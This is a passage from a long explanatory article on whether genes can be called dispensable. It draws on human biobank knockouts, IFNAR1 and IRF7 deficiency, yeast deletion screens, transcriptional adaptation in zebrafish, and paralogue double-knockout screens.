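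Testing one gene at a time avoids this problem but requires several people who lack the same gene. Lassen and colleagues combined records from 948,690 people in six biobanks, which are large collections of DNA and health data, and looked for links between knockouts and 41 diseases and traits. They found knockouts in 5,563 genes, but tested a gene only where at least five people in a group had two damaged copies. In the five biobanks where they could identify people with a different fault in each copy, only 1,253 genes had five or more loss-of-function knockouts. Most of the genes therefore have no reported harm because too few people lacked them to run the test.

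The researchers found 58 associations when they also included less severe variants. Of these, 17 seemed to depend on damage to both copies of a gene, and 12 of the 17 disappeared when the researchers removed variants already known to cause disease. The choice of variants also changed the size of an effect. People with two loss-of-function variants in ODAD1 had 14 times the usual odds of a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, probably because doctors had mistaken a rarer inherited lung disease for it. When the researchers counted every variant that alters the protein, the figure fell to 1.1. Many false entries in a list of knockouts would hide harm in the same way.

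The loss of some genes harms only some of the people who lack them. Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of GJB2, whose loss is a well-established cause of deafness. But population studies have found people who lack the gene and hear normally. One healthy person without a gene therefore does not prove that the next will be healthy, since other genes or the environment may have protected the first.

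Other losses cause harm later in life. In *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (2025), Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues found 81 people with a damaging variant in both copies of a gene on the list doctors use to decide which incidental genetic findings to report. More than half of these cases involved DNA repair genes, such as MUTYH. These people were well enough to volunteer in middle age, but Lassen and colleagues found that two damaged copies of MUTYH raise the odds of bowel cancer 3.7-fold.

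### Knockouts as a guide to drug safety

The best evidence that knockouts predict something useful comes from drug development. Many drugs work by inhibiting a protein, so finding a healthy person who has never had that protein is some reassurance that the drug will be safe. In *Characterising a healthy adult with a rare HAO1 knockout*, McGregor and colleagues (2020) used the case of one such woman to support a treatment for primary hyperoxaluria, a rare metabolic disease. They called her condition clinically silent "at least in her genetic background".

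Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 3,324 drugs that inhibit or block their targets. They checked whether Genes & Health contained a knockout for the target gene and whether the drug had moved beyond phase 1, the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Drugs whose targets had knockouts were 2.2 times more likely to have moved beyond phase 1, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.00005). The result was similar for drugs with a single target gene. They found no such pattern for drugs that activate their targets, as one would expect if the knockouts are informative about inhibition.

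The 2.2 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 60% of the other drugs passed phase 1, their odds of passing would be 1.5. Multiplying by 2.2 gives odds of 3.3, or a probability of 77%. A drug with a knockout for its target would then be about 1.3 times as likely to pass, which is useful but a smaller advantage than being 2.2 times as likely.

The association also doesn't hold for later trials, which test whether a drug works, or for cancer drugs. This makes sense for a measure of safety, because knowing that people can live without a protein doesn't show that blocking it will treat a disease, and doctors accept more severe side effects in cancer treatment.

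The cause of the association is harder to establish. The analysis counted a gene as having no knockout if none appeared in Genes & Health, although other datasets contain knockouts for thousands of genes that have none in this study. The comparison is therefore partly between genes whose loss-of-function variants are more common and genes whose variants are less common, and the two kinds of gene may differ in length, where they are active and how well researchers understand them. Companies may also have chosen some targets because earlier genetic studies suggested that inhibiting them was safe. The analysis also used the highest phase each drug had reached, so it did not distinguish a drug still in phase 1 from one that had failed there.

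The absence of human knockouts is a poor reason to reject a drug target. Minikel and colleagues compared the number of loss-of-function variants in each gene with the number that mutation alone should produce. The targets of approved drugs had 44% of the expected number, compared with 52% for genes in general, so selection had removed slightly more of these variants from drug targets. *Whole-genome sequencing of 3135 individuals* reports a difference in the same direction in Japan. HMGCR and PTGS2, the targets of statins and aspirin, have almost no surviving loss-of-function variants. Mice that lack either gene die, but millions of people take these drugs for years.

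The differences between a drug and an inherited loss can explain this. A drug usually reduces a protein's activity without eliminating it, may reach only some tissues, and acts in an adult who developed with the gene intact. The two findings are therefore compatible. If someone who lacks a gene is healthy, people are more likely to tolerate a drug that inhibits it, but a gene that an embryo needs may still be safe to inhibit in an adult.

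## IFNAR1 in Polynesia, a gene needed when certain viruses arrive

Health records cover only the circumstances that people have already encountered. Some children with no working copy of the gene IFNAR1 are well until they encounter a particular virus, which can be the weakened virus in a vaccine, and then become dangerously ill within days. *A loss-of-function IFNAR1 allele in Polynesia underlies severe viral diseases in homozygotes* (Bastard, Hsiao and colleagues, 2022) described seven children with no working copy. The variant responsible is fairly common in Samoa but almost absent from geneticists' reference databases.

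### What IFNAR1 does

A cell that detects a virus releases interferons, proteins that trigger antiviral defences in that cell and its neighbours. Humans make more than a dozen type I interferons, and some may be able to substitute for others, but all of them need the same receptor on the cell surface. IFNAR1 and a second gene, IFNAR2, each encode half of this receptor. When an interferon binds to it, enzymes inside the cell activate two proteins, STAT1 and STAT2, which enter the nucleus with a third protein and switch on antiviral genes.

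### Seven children from five families

The investigation began with a 12-month-old girl who had grown normally and tolerated two other live vaccines. Five days after her first MMR vaccine, which contains weakened measles, mumps and rubella viruses, she developed a reaction at the injection site. Her organs then failed, and she died on day 18. Doctors found vaccine strains of measles and mumps virus in her body, and giant cells characteristic of measles in her lungs and other organs. Her brother had died at the same age two years earlier, 21 days after his first MMR vaccine. His doctors had diagnosed overwhelming sepsis.

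A commercial test of the girl's blood and immune genes did not report on IFNAR1. The researchers then sequenced all her protein-coding genes and found a premature stop signal in both copies of IFNAR1. They found the same fault in DNA from her brother's preserved appendix and in five children from four other families. All seven children had western Polynesian ancestry, and the parents in each family were unrelated to each other.

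| Child | Health before the first MMR vaccine | After the vaccine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (family A) | Healthy | Multi-organ failure | Died on day 18 |
| 2 (brother of 1) | Healthy | Multi-organ failure | Died on day 21 |
| 3 (family B) | Probable viral brain infection at 2 months | Brain disease, severe inflammation | Died on day 72 |
| 4 (family C) | Very premature, with lung disease | Prolonged seizures, lung failure | Died four months later of another virus, RSV |
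| 5 (brother of 4) | Heart defect, several chest infections | Inflammation of the brain and its lining | Alive at 7, with hearing loss in one ear |
| 6 (family D) | Repeated viral pneumonia | Brain inflammation | Alive at 4, with profound hearing loss and developmental delay |
| 7 (family E) | Life-threatening RSV infection at 12 months | No complications | Alive at 13, after lung failure of unknown cause at 7 |

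Bastard and colleagues tested whether the variant disables the gene by adding either the normal gene or the variant to human cells that lacked IFNAR1. The normal gene raised the cells' response to interferon tenfold, while the variant produced no response. The variant makes a shortened protein that lacks the segment that anchors it in the cell surface. Skin cells from the third child did not respond to any of three type I interferons, but they responded normally to interferon gamma, which uses a different receptor. Adding a normal copy of IFNAR1 restored the response, so the fault was in that gene. Huynh, Gray and colleagues later found the same defect in immune cells from an eighth child, who became very ill ten days after an MMR vaccine but recovered (*A Novel Case of IFNAR1 Deficiency Identified a Common Canonical Splice Site*, 2024).

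These experiments show that the children lacked a working receptor, but researchers cannot tell from these cases how often its loss causes severe disease. Doctors found these children because they were ill, and would probably have missed a child without the gene who stayed well. The seventh child tolerated two doses of the vaccine, and the fifth tolerated a second dose after reacting badly to the first. People without IFNAR1 have also turned out to have a narrower range of severe infections than many researchers expected. Before finding such people, those researchers thought type I interferons were essential against most or all viruses.

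None of this is an argument against vaccinating Polynesian children. Measles killed 83 people in Samoa in 2019, mostly unvaccinated young children. Bastard and colleagues support continued vaccination and note that nobody observed severe adverse events in the mass campaign that ended the outbreak.

### How a survey could record such a child as healthy

Bastard and colleagues also looked for the variant in 1,285 Samoan adults. They found 32 people with one copy and none with two, an allele frequency of 32 ÷ 2,570, or about 0.0125. Squaring this, as before, gives 0.000156, or about one homozygote in 6,400 births. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the frequency (0.0085 to 0.0175) gives a range from one in 14,000 to one in 3,300. The expected number of homozygotes among the 1,285 adults was only 0.2, so finding none doesn't show whether homozygotes usually survive.

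A survey of the first girl on the day before her vaccination would have recorded a healthy child with no working IFNAR1. Her medical history contained an eye infection and a boil. Standard immune tests would probably have found nothing abnormal, because her antibody levels and her numbers of the main types of immune cell were normal even during her final illness.

Adults who lack IFNAR1 can also pass a health check. Bastard and colleagues cite two people without the gene, from Saudi Arabia and Turkey, who were healthy until they developed critical COVID-19 at ages 26 and 38. A year earlier, either could truthfully have declared themselves in good health, as the 1000 Genomes Project required of its participants.

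Doctors in the region now treat the loss of IFNAR1 as a life-threatening immune disorder, even in someone who seems well. In *Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Heritable IFNAR1 Deficiency in Oceania*, Verryt, Gray and colleagues (2026) advise withholding several live viral vaccines, including MMR, from people with the condition and offering them non-live vaccines and donated antibodies. They also recommend a broad test for viruses at the first sign of a viral illness. These recommendations are based mostly on expert consensus, because there are too few patients for trials.

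The guideline warns that many affected people appear healthy until their first infection with one of the viruses that endanger them. These include viruses other than those in vaccines. A 12-month-old boy in Tonga died during the 2014 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and testing after his death showed that he had two copies of the Polynesian variant. A cheap test for the variant can give a result within a week, but so far the only children who are screened before they have symptoms are relatives of known patients.

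### Why the databases missed the variant

Huynh and colleagues report that gnomAD, a public database of human genetic variants, contained one copy of the variant among 1,504,192 copies of the gene. Squaring that frequency would predict fewer than 0.01 homozygotes worldwide, but this calculation treats humanity as one randomly mating population and relies on a sample with very few Pacific people. A sample of 100 Samoans would have had about a 92% chance of containing the variant.

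Small samples can also miss the variant in populations that carry it. Bastard and colleagues found no copies in 22 people from Tonga, although some of their patients had Tongan ancestry. Even if the variant were as common in Tonga as in Samoa, a sample of 22 people would contain no copies 57% of the time.

Chance probably explains much of the variant's frequency in Samoa. A small group founded the population, which then stayed small for about 2,000 years, and in a small population a rare variant can become common by luck. Bastard and colleagues suggest that there may also have been no selection against the variant, because the islanders were rarely exposed to the relevant viruses before Europeans arrived. If so, people on the islands could once have lived without IFNAR1 far more safely than they can now. But the variant's frequency is weak evidence that selection was absent. At a frequency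 of 0.0125, only 1.25% of the copies are in homozygotes, so even if every homozygote died in childhood, selection would remove the variant very slowly.

Poor sampling can also make a harmless variant look dangerous. The child whom Huynh and colleagues studied had two copies of a variant in another immune gene, DOCK8. Several prediction programs rated the variant as damaging, and a clinical database listed it as probably harmful. But the variant is common in Polynesians, and the child's cells still made the DOCK8 protein. After further tests, the researchers concluded that the variant was probably neutral.

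### IRF7 and the first encounter with influenza

IFNAR1 lets cells respond to type I interferons, and IRF7 helps cells produce them. The first known patient without IRF7 was a girl who developed life-threatening influenza at age two and a half. *Life-threatening influenza and impaired interferon amplification in human IRF7 deficiency* (2015) reports that her immune cells made very little interferon in response to the virus and that the virus multiplied more than usual in her skin cells.

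According to Rockefeller University's *Genetic mutation helps explain why, in rare cases, flu can kill* (2015), yearly vaccination had since protected the girl from severe influenza, and other viruses had not made her nearly as ill. Her immune system could apparently form a useful memory of influenza without IRF7. Whether a person needs a gene can therefore depend on which infections and vaccines that person has already had.

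Campbell, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Respiratory viral infections in otherwise healthy humans with inherited IRF7 deficiency*, found four more cases among 927 adults with critical COVID-19 and 107 patients with severe influenza, bringing the known total to seven. Most had had only one severe viral illness, at ages ranging from 6 months to 50 years, and their antibodies showed that they had already overcome many common viruses. The researchers suggest this is because cells can make one of the interferons, IFN-β, without IRF7, and because the slower, virus-specific part of the immune system may compensate for the lack of the others.

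Two of the seven reached 49 and 50 without any severe viral illness, then developed life-threatening COVID-19. In 2019, after about half a century of ordinary infections, they would have looked like excellent evidence that people can do without IRF7.

### Yeast deletions under many conditions

Researchers can expose yeast to hundreds of hazards to find out when it needs a gene, which they cannot do with people. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) describes how a consortium deleted almost every gene of baker's yeast, one gene per strain, and marked each strain with its own DNA barcode. Researchers mix the strains, grow them together under a chosen condition and count the barcodes. If a strain needs its missing gene to grow well in that condition, its barcode becomes rarer. In a rich growth medium, 18.7% of the genes were essential, about 15% of the remaining deletions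 slowed growth, and the other genes seemed dispensable.

In 2008, Hillenmeyer and colleagues published 1,144 assays that exposed the strains to chemicals and other stresses. 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. The rich medium had been too easy a test to reveal these effects, just as a simple task can be too easy to reveal the effects of removing parts of a language model. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* reports an even higher share in a distantly related yeast, where tests under 129 conditions found effects for 3,492 of 3,506 deletions (99.6%).

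These percentages overstate how often yeast needs its genes. In nearly half of the effects in the fission yeast study, the strain grew better than expected without the gene. Running more tests also produces more apparent effects by chance. If each test had a 1% false-positive rate, a gene with no function would have a 73% chance of showing an effect in at least one of 129 independent tests.

A stricter criterion gives a much lower figure. Harrison, Papp and colleagues (2007), in *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast*, counted only deletions that killed the yeast or severely slowed its growth. Of 4,823 genes that yeast can lose in rich medium, 963 (20%) met this criterion in at least one of 31 conditions, and most of those met it in only one or a few. Testing more conditions would probably have raised the total, but the gap between 20% and 97% also reflects what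 each group counted as an effect.

Such results do not clearly distinguish genes that yeast needs only in certain conditions from genes that have a backup. Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017), in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*, examined 784 deletions that barely changed the activity of other genes under standard conditions. They attributed 29% of these results to redundancy and 71% to the growth conditions. But they attributed to growth conditions every case that did not meet their strict criteria for redundancy, so the 71% may include genes with undetected backups and genes that do nothing.

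A backup may work only in some environments. Yeast has two pathways for making phosphatidylcholine, a component of its membranes. Harrison and colleagues found that a strain without CHO2, a gene for one pathway, can rely on the other in rich medium. The strain grows slowly in a minimal medium without choline, a raw material for the second pathway.

### Genes that people may never need again

One could still argue that certain genes are unneeded in every environment their carriers will now meet. Most of the yeast assays used chemicals, many of which would never reach yeast outside a laboratory. In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) compiled 14,495 screens and found that virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one. But the median gene had a strong effect in only 0.6% of the screens that tested it. If yeast never meets those few conditions,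 it can do without the gene.

This argument is sound, because conditions that never occur can be left out. Losing a gene can even be an advantage. For example, losing FUT2 helps against norovirus. *Insights from human NF-κB knockouts* gives the examples of CCR5, whose loss protects against HIV, and caspase-12, whose loss increases resistance to sepsis.

But calling a gene dispensable in this sense requires predicting what its carriers will encounter, and such predictions can fail even when the gene's function is well understood. Yeast that cannot make the amino acid tryptophan grows well if the medium supplies it. Turco and colleagues found, however, that these strains grow poorly in the cold, which reduces their uptake of tryptophan, and are sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, which may interfere with its uptake or use.

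The forecast is most credible for genes that many people in several populations have lacked for generations, and much less credible for an immune gene that only a few healthy people are known to lack. The two adults without IRF7 could not have predicted the new virus that appeared when they were about 50.

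## The zebrafish gene egfl7 and the difference between inherited and sudden loss

The effect of losing a gene can also depend on how it is lost. A well-studied example is egfl7, a zebrafish gene for a protein that blood vessel cells release into the extracellular matrix, the material around them. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) compared fish that had a mutation in egfl7 with fish in which they had suddenly reduced the gene's product. The mutants had no obvious defects, but the other fish had severely malformed blood vessels.

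A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into RNA and then reading this copy, called the transcript. The mutants were knockouts, in which the gene is faulty. The other fish were knockdowns, in which the gene is intact but produces less working RNA or protein. Rossi and colleagues made the knockdowns by injecting embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to the transcript and stops the cell from reading it. If they had studied only the mutants, egfl7 would have looked dispensable.

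### Checking whether the morpholino was toxic

The mutants might have shown the effect of losing egfl7 more accurately than the knockdowns did. Morpholinos can poison embryos or interfere with other genes, and according to the review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, such side effects often explain why knockdowns have more severe defects than mutants.

Rossi and colleagues therefore injected the same morpholino into the egfl7 mutants. If the morpholino caused the defects by being toxic, it should have harmed the mutants as much as their normal siblings, but it harmed them less. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes the damage to the mutants' blood vessels as minor or absent. The result is also evidence against the mutants being healthy because they still made some working Egfl7 protein, since the morpholino should have blocked that protein and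 caused the defects. This control applies to the moderate dose the researchers used, and a higher dose could still be toxic.

They also reduced egfl7 activity with CRISPR interference, in which a disabled gene-editing protein binds to the gene and hinders its copying into RNA. These fish had severe vascular defects too. Two such different reagents are unlikely to cause the same defect as a side effect.

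The researchers then looked for genes and proteins that were more abundant in the mutants but not in the knockdowns. They found several, including Emilins, which are also extracellular matrix proteins. Supplying matrix genes from this set to embryos with the morpholino could rescue their blood vessels. This is evidence of compensation and not just redundancy, because the Emilins' usual level was too low to protect the knockdowns.

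Savage, Kurusamy and colleagues found the same pattern in another zebrafish gene, tmem33 (*tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis*, 2019). Fish with a two-letter deletion in both copies of the gene developed normally and survived to adulthood, but knocking the gene down with either a morpholino or CRISPR interference impaired blood vessel growth. The mutants were partly resistant to the morpholino, and adding tmem33 RNA to the knockdown fish repaired their defects. The researchers inferred that the mutants were compensating for the lost gene, although these results alone don't identify which genes compensate.

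### How a faulty transcript can activate related genes

Researchers call the proposed mechanism transcriptional adaptation. It begins with the faulty transcript and not with the missing protein:

1. The cell copies the mutated gene into RNA as usual.
2. As the cell reads the transcript, it reaches a stop signal too early. Its quality-control machinery, which includes the protein UPF1, then breaks the transcript down.
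3. Fragments of the transcript enter the nucleus, probably attached to a protein called ILF3.
4. The fragments pair with RNA from genes that have a similar sequence, and ILF3 brings in other proteins that make those genes more active.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* that the second step is important. They first injected normal egfl7 RNA into egfl7 mutants so that the fish could make the missing protein. The related gene emilin3a stayed unusually active, which suggests that the lack of protein was not the trigger. They found the same for three other zebrafish genes.

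Next, they disabled upf1 in fish with mutations in three other genes. The fish broke down less of the faulty transcripts, and the related genes no longer became more active. The researchers also made related genes more active in normal embryos by injecting RNA without the protective cap that slows its breakdown. RNA with a sequence that resisted breakdown did not have this effect. The response in these mutants therefore depended on transcript breakdown, which was also enough to start it in fish with no mutation.

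El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) propose the third and fourth steps as a working model in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*. They found that mouse cells without ILF3 still broke down the faulty transcript but had a weaker response. When they attached ILF3 to RNA from a chosen gene, that gene became more active.

The response depends on sequence similarity. In the 2019 experiments on three kinds of mutant mouse cells, at least half of the genes that resembled the mutated gene became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes. But genes with similar sequences do not always have similar functions, and an activated gene compensates only if its protein can do the missing protein's job.

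### Mutations that leave no transcript

If breakdown of the transcript is the trigger, a mutation that prevents the cell from making any transcript should not start the response. El-Brolosy and Kontarakis's team tested this by deleting either whole genes or their promoters, the regions where copying into RNA begins. For egfl7, the results from the two zebrafish studies fit together as follows:

| How the fish lost egfl7 function | Transcript | Emilin activity | Blood vessels |
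|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited small mutation | Made, then broken down | Raised | No obvious defects |
| Morpholino | Made but not read | Not raised | Severe defects |
| CRISPR interference | Copying obstructed | Not raised | Severe defects |
| Inherited deletion of the whole gene | None | Raised, but less | Pronounced defects |

The last row is the most informative because these fish inherited the loss, as the healthy mutants did, but were not healthy. Whether the loss was inherited or sudden therefore cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Their health depends here on whether the cell makes a transcript and breaks it down.

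A large deletion may also remove other working DNA. The egfl7 gene contains the sequence for miR-126, a small regulatory RNA that affects blood vessels, so losing it might account for some of the damage. But the same pattern appears in two other genes. Fish without any hbegfa transcript had slow blood circulation, unlike fish with a seven-letter deletion in the same gene. Mouse cells without the Rela promoter died more readily when exposed to an inflammatory protein than cells with a smaller Rela mutation. In both cases, the mutation that left no transcript also did not activate the related gene.

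Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, examined the effect of how a gene is lost separately from when it is lost. They studied the gene Actg1 in mouse cells, whose paralogue Actg2 becomes more active when cells break down Actg1 transcripts. Two mutations that introduced an early stop signal in Actg1 raised Actg2 activity far more than large deletions of Actg1 did.

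The researchers then left the Actg1 gene intact and cut its RNA transcripts with a protein called Cas13d. Within 14 hours, Actg2 was more active, although the amount of Actg1 protein had not measurably changed. A sudden loss of RNA can therefore also start the response, before the cell is short of the protein.

In a third experiment, they inserted a self-cutting piece of RNA into the Actg1 transcript. This lowered transcript levels by 53.3% in one cell line and 92.8% in another, and Actg2 activity rose more in the second. These results are hard to reconcile with a rival theory, in which a protein called Upf3a starts the response by binding to transcripts with an early stop signal, because neither cutting method requires such a signal. Xie and colleagues say the cut transcripts caused at least a response like transcriptional adaptation, since one of its usual features, a loosening of the DNA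 packaging around Actg2, was absent.

Timing can still matter for other kinds of compensation. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lack Sirt1 in every cell from conception and have no obvious liver defects, while mice that lose it only in liver cells develop fatty livers. The first group may adapt during development, but the loss of Sirt1 in other organs could also explain the difference. In AI research, the nearest equivalent to developing without a gene is retraining a model without one of its components.

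### Human deletions and the missing trigger

A person with a homozygous deletion of an entire gene makes no transcript from it, so the cell has no transcript to break down. If transcriptional adaptation works in people as it does in fish and mouse cells, it cannot be the main reason such a person is healthy. This applies to the woman without PTCHD3, but perhaps not to the two fathers in the same study, whose cells might still have made a faulty transcript from the copy with a frameshift.

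The genes that Sudmant and colleagues found entirely missing must therefore seem dispensable for another reason, such as redundancy or harm that nobody has measured. Compensation can also begin with the loss of the protein. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of Rpl22, a mouse gene whose protein normally limits the activity of its paralogue Rpl22l1. Without Rpl22, the paralogue becomes more active and the mice make proteins normally. This kind of compensation does not need a faulty transcript, so a complete deletion could start it.

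In one respect, tolerance of a complete deletion is stronger evidence that a gene is dispensable than tolerance of a premature stop, because the deletion removes one way the cell could have compensated. So a healthy person with a premature stop in both copies of a gene may not be a good guide to the effects of losing the whole gene. The 2019 paper notes that earlier surveys found healthy people with loss-of-function variants in both copies of the human gene EGFL7, and it proposes checking whether related genes are more active in these people. If those genes are more active, a complete deletion of EGFL7 could be more harmful than the variants, as it was in zebrafish.

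El-Brolosy and colleagues made the same comparison in human cells in a 2026 study. They disrupted 84 genes by cutting them, which tends to produce faulty transcripts, and compared the results with those from silencing the genes, which prevents most transcription. They found 754 pairs of genes in which cutting the first activated the second considerably more than silencing did. But they also found 2,559 pairs with the opposite pattern, which means many of the differences between the two methods must have other causes. They tested five of the 754 pairs individually and confirmed all five. In each pair, the activation disappeared when they removed UPF1 or ILF3.

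### Partial deletions

Many deletions remove only part of a gene, and whether the trigger remains depends on which part is missing:

- If the deletion removes the promoter, the cell may make no transcript, even if all of the protein-coding sequence is intact. Some of the patients in McGuigan and colleagues' map had deletions of this kind.
- If it removes an internal piece and shifts the reading frame, the cell may make a transcript with an early stop signal and break it down. The trigger is then present, as it is with a small frameshift.
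- If it removes an internal piece but keeps the reading frame, the transcript may be stable and produce a shortened protein. The trigger is absent, but the protein may still work.
- If it removes the normal stop signal, the cell may break down the transcript by another pathway. This happened in one line of Actg1 mutant cells and also activated Actg2.

A human example is Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which results from faults in the gene for dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells when they contract. According to *Transcriptional adaptation upregulates utrophin in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, patients with frameshifts or premature stops in this gene have raised levels of a related protein, utrophin, while earlier work reported no such rise in patients with deletions that keep the reading frame.

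Transcriptional adaptation would predict this, but patients with the second kind of deletion may also have some working dystrophin and so less need for utrophin. El-Brolosy and Stainier mention that utrophin did not rise in mice after a knockdown of dystrophin. This helps to choose between the explanations because it suggests that a shortage of dystrophin is not enough to cause the rise. The extra utrophin compensates only partly, since the patients with raised levels still have the disease.

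Even a transcript that the cell breaks down may lack the sequence needed to activate a paralogue. The 2026 study traced the activation of Actg2 to a stretch of 75 letters in the Actg1 transcript. Deleting this stretch from mutant cells greatly weakened the response. A partial deletion in a person could remove the sequence that would have activated a useful paralogue. DNA sequencing can show which part of a gene is missing, but showing whether the person's cells are compensating requires measuring RNA, and preferably protein, in the relevant tissue.

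### Little sign of the response in yeast and wheat

Most of the evidence for transcriptional adaptation comes from a few genes that researchers deliberately mutated. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, looked for it among natural mutations in 282 wild yeast strains. They studied 2,863 cases in which a strain had one intact copy of a gene and one with a mutation likely to cut the protein short. The strains had less RNA from the damaged copies, as expected if the cells were breaking it down. But the intact copies and the paralogues were not generally more active than usual, and on average both were slightly less active.

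The researchers did find an increase among the quarter of affected genes whose activity normally varies least between strains, but a 2.7% increase could hardly make up for a missing copy.

This is good evidence against a general response in yeast, but weaker evidence about people who lack a gene. All the strains still had one intact copy, and in zebrafish the response was weaker in animals with one faulty copy than in those with two. Yeast also lacks ILF3 and breaks down faulty transcripts differently, perhaps without leaving fragments stable enough to activate other genes.

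Wheat is a useful test because it has several nearly identical versions of many genes, inherited from the different species that combined to form it. Bread wheat typically has three versions and pasta wheat two. Dorussen, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Homoeolog expression in polyploid wheat mutants shows limited transcriptional compensation*, examined plants with a premature stop in one version and checked whether the others became more active. To see how often this happens anyway, they made the same comparison for silent mutations, which do not alter the protein:

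| Plants | Groups of genes with a premature stop | Another version more active | Same result after a silent mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread wheat | 158 | 4 (2.5%) | 3.8% |
| Bread wheat, separate dataset | 30 | 1 (3.3%) | 3.5% |
| Pasta wheat | 101 | 3 (3.0%) | 1.5% |

None of the differences between premature stops and silent mutations was statistically significant. The amount of mutated transcript fell significantly in only 21–42% of cases in the four main bread wheat lines, so a weak trigger may partly explain the low rates. But even if all four increases in the first row occurred in those cases, the rate among them would be at most about 12%.

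The PHS1 genes of pasta wheat avoid this problem. A premature stop in either version reduced that version's transcript to less than a fifth of the normal amount, but the other version did not become more active. Earlier work had shown that plants with one faulty version have normal starch granules, while plants with two have abnormal ones. Either version at its ordinary level of activity is therefore enough for normal granules.

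## Duplicate genes, harmless to lose alone and harmful to lose together

More than 60% of human genes have at least one paralogue, so many might have a backup, as the PHS1 genes of pasta wheat do. Removing both a gene and its paralogue tests this directly.

### How two genes come to share a job

When a gene is duplicated, the two copies at first do the same thing. Most duplicates then pick up damaging mutations and disappear within a few million years. In the pairs that survive, one copy may take on a new function, or the two may divide the original functions between them.

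Duplicate genes can nevertheless keep some overlap in function for a long time. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, discuss two reasons. A mutation that destroys the shared function may also damage a function that only one copy performs, so selection removes the mutation. Alternatively, the cell may need the combined output of both copies. In their data, more than 60% of the pairs whose copies backed each other up most broadly are over 445 million years old.

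Recent duplicates are not especially good backups, although they have had less time to change. Duplication often copies only part of a gene, and the new copy may be active in only a few tissues. Of 186 pairs that arose in primates, only 48 matched along their full length.

### Knocking out both genes

A double-knockout screen tests many pairs of genes at once. Researchers use CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a place specified by a short guide RNA. Some cells receive guides for both genes in a pair, and others receive a guide for one gene and a control guide. After the cells grow together for several weeks, the researchers count the guides to see which cells have become rarer.

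Suppose losing gene A leaves 80% of the usual number of cells and losing gene B leaves 90%. If the effects are independent, losing both should leave 72%. If only 10% remain, at least one gene was protecting the cells against the loss of the other. Geneticists call this a negative interaction because the cells grow less than expected. They also use "synthetic lethal" loosely, for pairs whose joint loss slows growth without killing every cell.

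Thompson, Ranzani and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial CRISPR screen identifies fitness effects of gene paralogues*, tested 1,191 gene pairs in three human cell lines. They found 105 interacting pairs, of which 72 were paralogues. Nine pairs, all of them paralogues, interacted in all three lines.

One well-studied pair is CNOT7 and CNOT8, whose proteins help break down RNA transcripts. Thompson and colleagues marked cells that received the CNOT7 guide with a blue protein and cells that received the CNOT8 guide with a red one, so the same dish contained cells with neither guide, one guide or both. Between days 4 and 14, the cells with both guides declined more than expected from the effects of each guide alone.

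Harle, Offord and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*, tested CNOT7 and CNOT8 in 27 cancer cell lines and found an interaction in 25. They counted an interaction only if its score was below −0.5, its false discovery rate was below 1%, and neither gene was essential alone. The results in the other two lines also leaned towards an interaction, but one had a score of −0.455 and the other had a false discovery rate of 6.6%.

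Restoring a missing gene gives further evidence that it acts as a backup. Thompson and colleagues studied two cancer cell lines in which FAM50B was inactive. Knocking out its paralogue FAM50A severely reduced their growth, but adding a working FAM50B gene protected them. But FAM50B does not fully replace FAM50A. People who inherit a weakened FAM50A gene can have a syndrome that includes developmental delay, so a backup that keeps cells growing may not be enough for normal development.

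Whether a gene seems dispensable can depend on whether its duplicate is active. In the lung and pancreatic cancer lines that Harle and colleagues studied, NAA11 was barely active and its duplicate, NAA10, appeared to be essential. In the melanoma lines, NAA11 was highly active and cells could lose NAA10, but losing both genes slowed their growth. Of the 472 gene pairs in the screen, 117 interacted in at least one line, and more than half of those did so in five lines or fewer.

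Different screens also give different results. Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, reanalysed five sets of paralogue screens with a single method and found 388 interacting pairs, only 26 of which appeared in more than one set. Part of the disagreement arose because the studies had tested few of the same pairs. Differences in technique probably explain some of the rest, so one negative result is weak evidence that a pair has no shared function.

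### Genes that tumours lose

Tumours provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Their cells often lose stretches of DNA, and cells that lose a gene they need tend to die out. If paralogues act as backups, homozygous deletions in tumours should affect genes with a paralogue more often than genes without one.

De Kegel and Ryan (2023), in *Paralog dispensability shapes homozygous deletion patterns in tumor genomes*, tested this in two collections totalling 11,725 tumours. They excluded genes known to drive cancer, because losing some of those helps a tumour grow, and counted a gene as lost only if its entire coding region was missing. Their counts give the following comparison:

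| Genes | Total | Lost in at least one tumour | Lost in at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a paralogue | 10,588 | 4,253 (40%) | 1,179 (11%) |
| Without a paralogue | 6,310 | 2,192 (35%) | 534 (8%) |

Other features of the genome could produce this difference. A deletion that removes a tumour-suppressing gene often also removes neighbouring genes, and DNA breaks more easily in some regions than in others. The researchers therefore adjusted for gene length and for distance from tumour suppressors, fragile sites and the ends and centres of chromosomes. Genes with a paralogue still had 1.26 times the odds of at least one homozygous deletion, and 1.47 times the odds of three or more.

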